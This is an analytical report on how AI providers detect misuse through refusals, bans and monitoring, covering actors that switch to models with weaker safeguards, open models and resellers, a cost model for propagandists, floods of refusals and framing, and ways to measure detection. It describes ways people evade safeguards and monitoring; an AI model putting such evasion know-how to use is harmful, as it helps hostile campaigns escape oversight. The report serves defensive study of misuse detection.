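| New accounts | The account's history | The same template or way of working |
| Reseller | The user's identity and location | Differences in content within the reseller's account |
| Stolen key | A separate account to examine | A sudden change in the work done with the key |
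| Another company's model | All later requests | Tips and shared indicators |
| Open model on the actor's own computer | All later requests | Published posts, or traces on victims' networks |

Organised actors can now automate some of their adaptation. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild it until the products no longer did. An actor could automate its response to refusals in a similar way, but not its response to silent flags, which it cannot see. Silent flags are therefore likely to remain useful for longer.

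### Zhipu's change of target

The clearest published example of an actor comparing safeguards is Zhipu, the Chinese company that sells its GLM models abroad as Z.ai. According to Anthropic, Zhipu targeted the hacking abilities of leading American models ahead of the release of its own GLM 5.3. Its researchers turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to retrieve hidden text. They then needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that Zhipu could learn from its answers.

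Zhipu's staff first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Its cybersecurity safeguards made the attempts less productive, and the staff eventually gave up on it. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. They collected the other company's model's answers to the challenges and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

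By this account, safeguards made a well-funded company abandon the model it wanted, but it continued the project with two replacements, one of which was Anthropic's own. A provider that protects its newest model well but keeps older ones available under looser safeguards may just be shifting misuse to its older models.

Anthropic does not disclose how many requests Fable refused, how long the staff kept trying, or whether the refusals helped investigators find them. Outsiders can't check the story, though the admission about Opus 4.6 makes it somewhat more credible.

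Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. This is only weak evidence that their safeguards deter people, because Fable was available for at most three of the nine months the report covers.

A change of model can be a lead. If Fable refuses a set of unusual challenges on Monday and the same challenges reach Opus 4.6 on Thursday, a provider that compares requests across its models can connect the two attempts, even if the accounts are new. A provider that analyses each model separately would miss the connection, because it would see only one group of users stopping and another starting.

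### Open models and resold access

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the attackers combine software originally written for security testers with "cheap, capable open models", which anyone can download and run, or "illegal API resellers". This lets them attack quickly and persistently at low cost.

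Requests sent through a reseller still reach the provider's model, so the provider can record and compare any refusals. If attackers instead run a model on their own computer, the provider receives nothing, and only the attackers see the refusals.

Those refusals may not hinder attackers much either. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome and that an attacker can always try again in a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with very simple instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

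Attackers who use open models are still visible to their victims. The British officials said that fast, large-scale attacks generate a lot of "noise" that defenders can track. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they also said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly write new malware for each attack, which makes it harder to link attacks to one group by the tools used.

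### What monitoring costs a propagandist

A provider's ability to deter an influence operation depends partly on what alternatives the operators have. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models the operators' choice for short social media posts. It includes the cost of producing the posts but not the cost of maintaining the fake accounts that publish them, which may be higher.

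| Symbol | Meaning | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| w | A propagandist's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can generate and check a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| p | Share of the model's posts that are usable | Varied |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| λ | Chance that the provider detects misuse from any one post | Varied |
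| P | Cost of each detection to the propagandist | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| n | Usable posts the campaign needs | Varied |

The wages and working speeds come from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, so they may not fit campaigns elsewhere.

Writing a post by hand costs w/L. Without monitoring, a usable post from a model costs (w/(αL) + IC)/p, because somebody has to check the unusable posts too. On average, a model becomes cheaper than writing by hand once about a quarter of its posts are usable.

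Monitoring adds the cost of replacing lost accounts. The cost of the whole campaign is then

C(n) = min[nw/L, (n/p)(w/(αL) + IC) + P × D].

D is the number of detections, a random number that averages λn/p. The formula takes the lower of two costs because the propagandist can always go back to writing by hand.

The next table applies the formula to the midpoints of Musser's ranges, with the assumption that 75% of the model's posts are usable. Writing a post by hand then costs 36.5 cents.

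| Chance of detection per post | Cost per usable post from the model | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cents | Model |
| 0.1% | 10.3 cents | Model |
| 1% | 18.6 cents | Model |
| 3% | 36.8 cents | About equal |
| 10% | 101 cents | Writing by hand |

Musser ran 10,000 simulations with values from across the ranges and found a similar pattern. Monitoring hardly matters if the chance of detection is below about 0.1% per post. Costs become noticeable between 0.1% and 1%, and somewhere between 1% and 10% the propagandist stops using the model. If 75% of the model's posts are usable, the propagandist stops at a detection rate of about 4% on average, which means losing an account about every 25 posts.

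The result changes if the propagandist can switch to an open model instead of writing by hand. Let p₁ be the usable share of the monitored model's posts and p₂ that of the open model's. If both models cost the same to run, the propagandist stays with the monitored one only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂.

Suppose the shares are 75% and 70%. With the same midpoints, a detection rate of 0.07% is enough to make the propagandist switch to the open model, but the cost of a usable post rises only from 9.4 to 10.1 cents. Over ten million posts, monitoring costs the campaign at most about $67,000, compared with up to $2.7 million without the open model.

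Musser puts the maximum at under $250,000 if the open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one. (The paper also gives $740,000 for models with usable shares of 75% and 70%, but that figure doesn't seem to follow from the formula.)

Several of the 2023 assumptions now look too favourable to monitoring. Musser's examples assume that the monitored model is better for the job, but the British warning suggests that open models are now good enough for many attackers. Refusals further reduce the monitored model's advantage, because a post it refuses to write is unusable. A less capable open model that never refuses may produce a larger share of usable posts. If the open model's share (p₂) is higher than the monitored model's (p₁), the propagandist prefers the open model even without monitoring.

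The model also includes the cost of a person checking every post. The Bangladeshi operation ran with minimal human oversight, so its operator avoided most of that cost. At the midpoint values, an unchecked post costs about a cent to generate, and switching to a slightly worse open model adds a fraction of a cent.

Another assumption is that a detected propagandist needs at most two hours to resume work. A reseller with spare accounts might need only minutes, but rebuilding after a ban on a whole cluster of accounts could take weeks. The formula multiplies λ, the detection rate, by P, the propagandist's cost per detection, so making each detection ten times as expensive has the same effect on average as detecting ten times as often. A provider that can't detect more posts can still raise P by closing linked accounts together or requiring identity checks.

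λ is constant in the formula, but in practice it falls as an actor learns to avoid detection and rises as the provider learns to recognise the actor's methods. A provider could measure a rate of 2% in its own tests but have a much lower one against a campaign that has already lost a few accounts.

### When misuse moves elsewhere

If actors can switch so easily, refusals and bans may only move misuse elsewhere. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, and the surveillance platform in Mali kept running on local models after Anthropic banned its developer. A provider could report fewer campaigns every year even if the public saw just as much propaganda.

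An actor that moves to another model still loses time and often quality. For example, a campaign might plan to publish 1,000 posts a day for 60 days. If moving takes five days and the new model produces only 800 usable posts a day, the campaign publishes 44,000 posts instead of 60,000, or 27% fewer. If it can switch within an hour to an equally good open model, it loses almost nothing.

An actor who plans a covert campaign through a reseller may also give up some secrecy, because resellers can read their customers' requests and some sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that people used to reach Claude. If the actor moves to another major provider instead, a second team of investigators might notice the campaign, and the two companies can compare what they find.

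By contrast, an actor who runs a model on their own computer hides the work from every AI company. The case for monitoring is therefore strong when the alternatives are resellers and rival providers, but much weaker when an open model can do the job. An open model is probably good enough for a campaign that needs short comments, but an actor who needs the strongest available model for a difficult intrusion would lose more by switching.

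Displacement can also make things worse. Zhipu's staff moved to models they expected to help them more with hacking. After a move, the first provider can no longer see what the actor does. If it knows where the actor has gone, it should warn the other company. Otherwise, it should not count the departure as a campaign prevented.

### Floods of refusals and framed accounts

Actors who learn that a provider investigates refusals could use disposable accounts to trigger large numbers of them. This might hide the refusals from a real campaign. There is little public evidence of actors doing this.

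Suppose investigators read 100 leads a week and half are real. An actor then adds 900 false leads that look just as serious. If the investigators choose 100 of the 1,000 at random, they will find about five real ones instead of 50. But accounts created cheaply and in bulk usually share a template, a supplier or a sign-up pattern. If the provider groups the 900 into one cluster, the investigators have 101 leads to read instead of 1,000. They should still examine a random sample of accounts in the cluster, since the actor may have hidden a real campaign among them.

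A flood could also distort the ranking. He and Loh's score compares the share of a cluster's accounts that had a refusal with the share among all accounts. In the earlier example, a cluster in which eight of 20 accounts had a refusal scored 6.1 when the general share was 2%. If the general share rose to 4%, the cluster's score would fall to 4.1. On a service with 50 million accounts, that rise would take more than a million new accounts, which is hardly practical. If the provider calculated the share separately for a language with 50,000 accounts, about 1,040 would be enough. The provider can protect small groups by calculating the general share from accounts that existed before the rise.

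Framing is an attempt to make innocent people look like part of a campaign. Someone who wanted to silence a residents' group could put the group's public letter template in requests that the model will refuse. The shared template would then link the group's accounts to the accounts that sent those requests. An investigator should ask whether an outsider could have created a link. Anyone can copy a template or use the same VPN, but it is much harder to make an old account's payment history match a stranger's.

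A useful test is for the provider to set aside the suspicious accounts in the cluster and look at what the others have sent. If they have sent only ordinary letters, the provider has no good reason to ban them, however closely their template matches. It also shouldn't tell other companies that the template identifies a campaign.

When someone steals a key, its owner can appear responsible for the thief's requests, even if the thief didn't intend to frame them. Anthropic lists this cover as one of the things attackers gain from a stolen key, along with something to sell and free use of a model. It also describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude. The service secretly used another model and stole its customers' Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Those customers could end up with many of a stranger's refused requests on their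 records.

The investigator can look for a sudden change in subject, language or working hours, especially if the owner's usual work continues alongside it. Such a change doesn't prove theft, since a company may have hired a new employee in another country. Asking the owner is usually the quickest way to find out.

### Measuring success

The number of accounts a provider bans is a poor measure of success, because it looks better when an actor opens 1,000 accounts instead of ten. The provider should count campaigns and use several measures together. The invented figures below describe a year in which the provider confirmed 49 campaigns.

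| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision per investigation | 49 of 140 investigations found a campaign (35%) | It rises if investigators avoid difficult cases |
| Time from first refusal to action | Median of 9 days | It omits campaigns without refusals and those nobody found |
| Campaigns first found through refusals | 10 of 49 (20%) | Other signals might have found some of them anyway |
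| Return rate within 90 days of a ban | 15 of 49 (31%) | It falls if returning actors become harder to recognise |
| Wrongful bans | 8 of 400 randomly re-examined bans (2%) | Reviewers may repeat the original mistake |
| Planted test campaigns detected | 7 of 20 (35%) | The tests may be easier to find than real campaigns |

Measurements of time to action should include campaigns that the provider discovered through tips. Suppose five campaigns lasted 2, 5, 9, 30 and 120 days after their first refusal, and the provider learned of the last one only from a journalist. The median is nine days, but the mean is 33. The 120-day case may be the most useful, because the provider can investigate why the refusals went unread for four months.

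To count campaigns first found through refusals, investigators should record what prompted each investigation on the day it begins. If they decide afterwards, they may credit a striking refusal that they noticed only later. The provider can also rerun its ranking without refusals. If seven of the ten campaigns would still have reached the top, refusals added three, or 6% of the year's total. This smaller figure is a better basis for deciding whether using refusals is worth the cost and the loss of privacy.

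A falling return rate may mean that the actors have given up, moved to another company or returned without being recognised. Tips from other companies can help distinguish these possibilities.

In a planted test, staff or contractors imitate a campaign without telling the investigators. They might write comments about an imaginary politician and never publish them. Someone outside the investigation team should keep a list of the test accounts, so that nobody reports them to the police, shares their details with other companies or uses them to train the ranking system. The tests should include campaigns that cause few refusals, use less common languages or return with new accounts after a ban. Otherwise, the provider mostly measures how well it finds campaigns like those it already knows.

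Twenty tests are too few for a precise result. If the provider detects seven, its real detection rate for such campaigns could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. An increase to nine the following year would not show that detection had improved.

### Estimating how many campaigns nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a later catch is marked. A provider can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to campaigns discovered in two different ways.

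Of the 49 campaigns in the example, the provider found 40 internally, and outside tips revealed 15. Six appear in both groups, so the total is 40 + 15 − 6 = 49. Internal detection found six of the 15 campaigns revealed by tips, or 40%. If it found the same share of all campaigns, its 40 were 40% of the total, and there were 100 campaigns:

N = (40 × 15)/6 = 100.

That leaves 51 campaigns that nobody found. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six campaigns that were found by both tips and internal detection. With 15 tips, internal detection could plausibly have caught anywhere from 16% to 68% of campaigns, which would put the total between 59 and 245.

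The calculation also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a campaign found internally is as likely as any other to prompt a tip. This is rarely true, because large, careless campaigns are easy for both the provider and outsiders to notice. In the next example, the true number of campaigns is 140.

| Kind of campaign | Number | Found internally | Revealed by tips | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
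| Noisy | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Quiet | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 140 | 40 | 15 | 6 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but 91 campaigns remain unseen, not 51. The noisy campaigns inflate the overlap, which makes internal detection look better than it is.

Calculating each row separately gives the correct answers of 40 and 100. But the estimate for quiet campaigns then depends on a single case found by both methods. With two such cases the estimate would be 50, and with none it would be undefined.

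Sharing information can inflate the overlap too. Suppose the provider received tips about three of the six campaigns in both groups only because it had sent its indicators to another company. Without those three tips, the estimate is (40 × 12)/3 = 160. A similar error occurs if a tip prompts an internal search and the provider then counts the campaign as found both ways. A campaign should count as an internal discovery only if the provider found it before receiving the tip or without using it.

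Early bans have the opposite effect. They make the estimated total too high, because outsiders can't notice a campaign that the provider stops before it publishes anything. Suppose two campaigns that the provider stopped early would otherwise have prompted tips. There would have been 17 tips and an overlap of eight instead of six, giving a lower estimate of 85.

The method cannot count campaigns that could never appear in one of the sources. A campaign that uses only an open model on its own computers never appears in the provider's data, and one that sends private messages to a few people may never prompt a tip. The provider has to decide which campaigns the estimate covers, such as those that used its models and published something outsiders could see.

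Planted tests are a partial check, because their organisers know how many campaigns they created. In the example, internal detection found 35% of the planted campaigns and 40% of those revealed by tips, so the two results are compatible. If it had found 80% of the planted campaigns, the tests would probably have been too easy.
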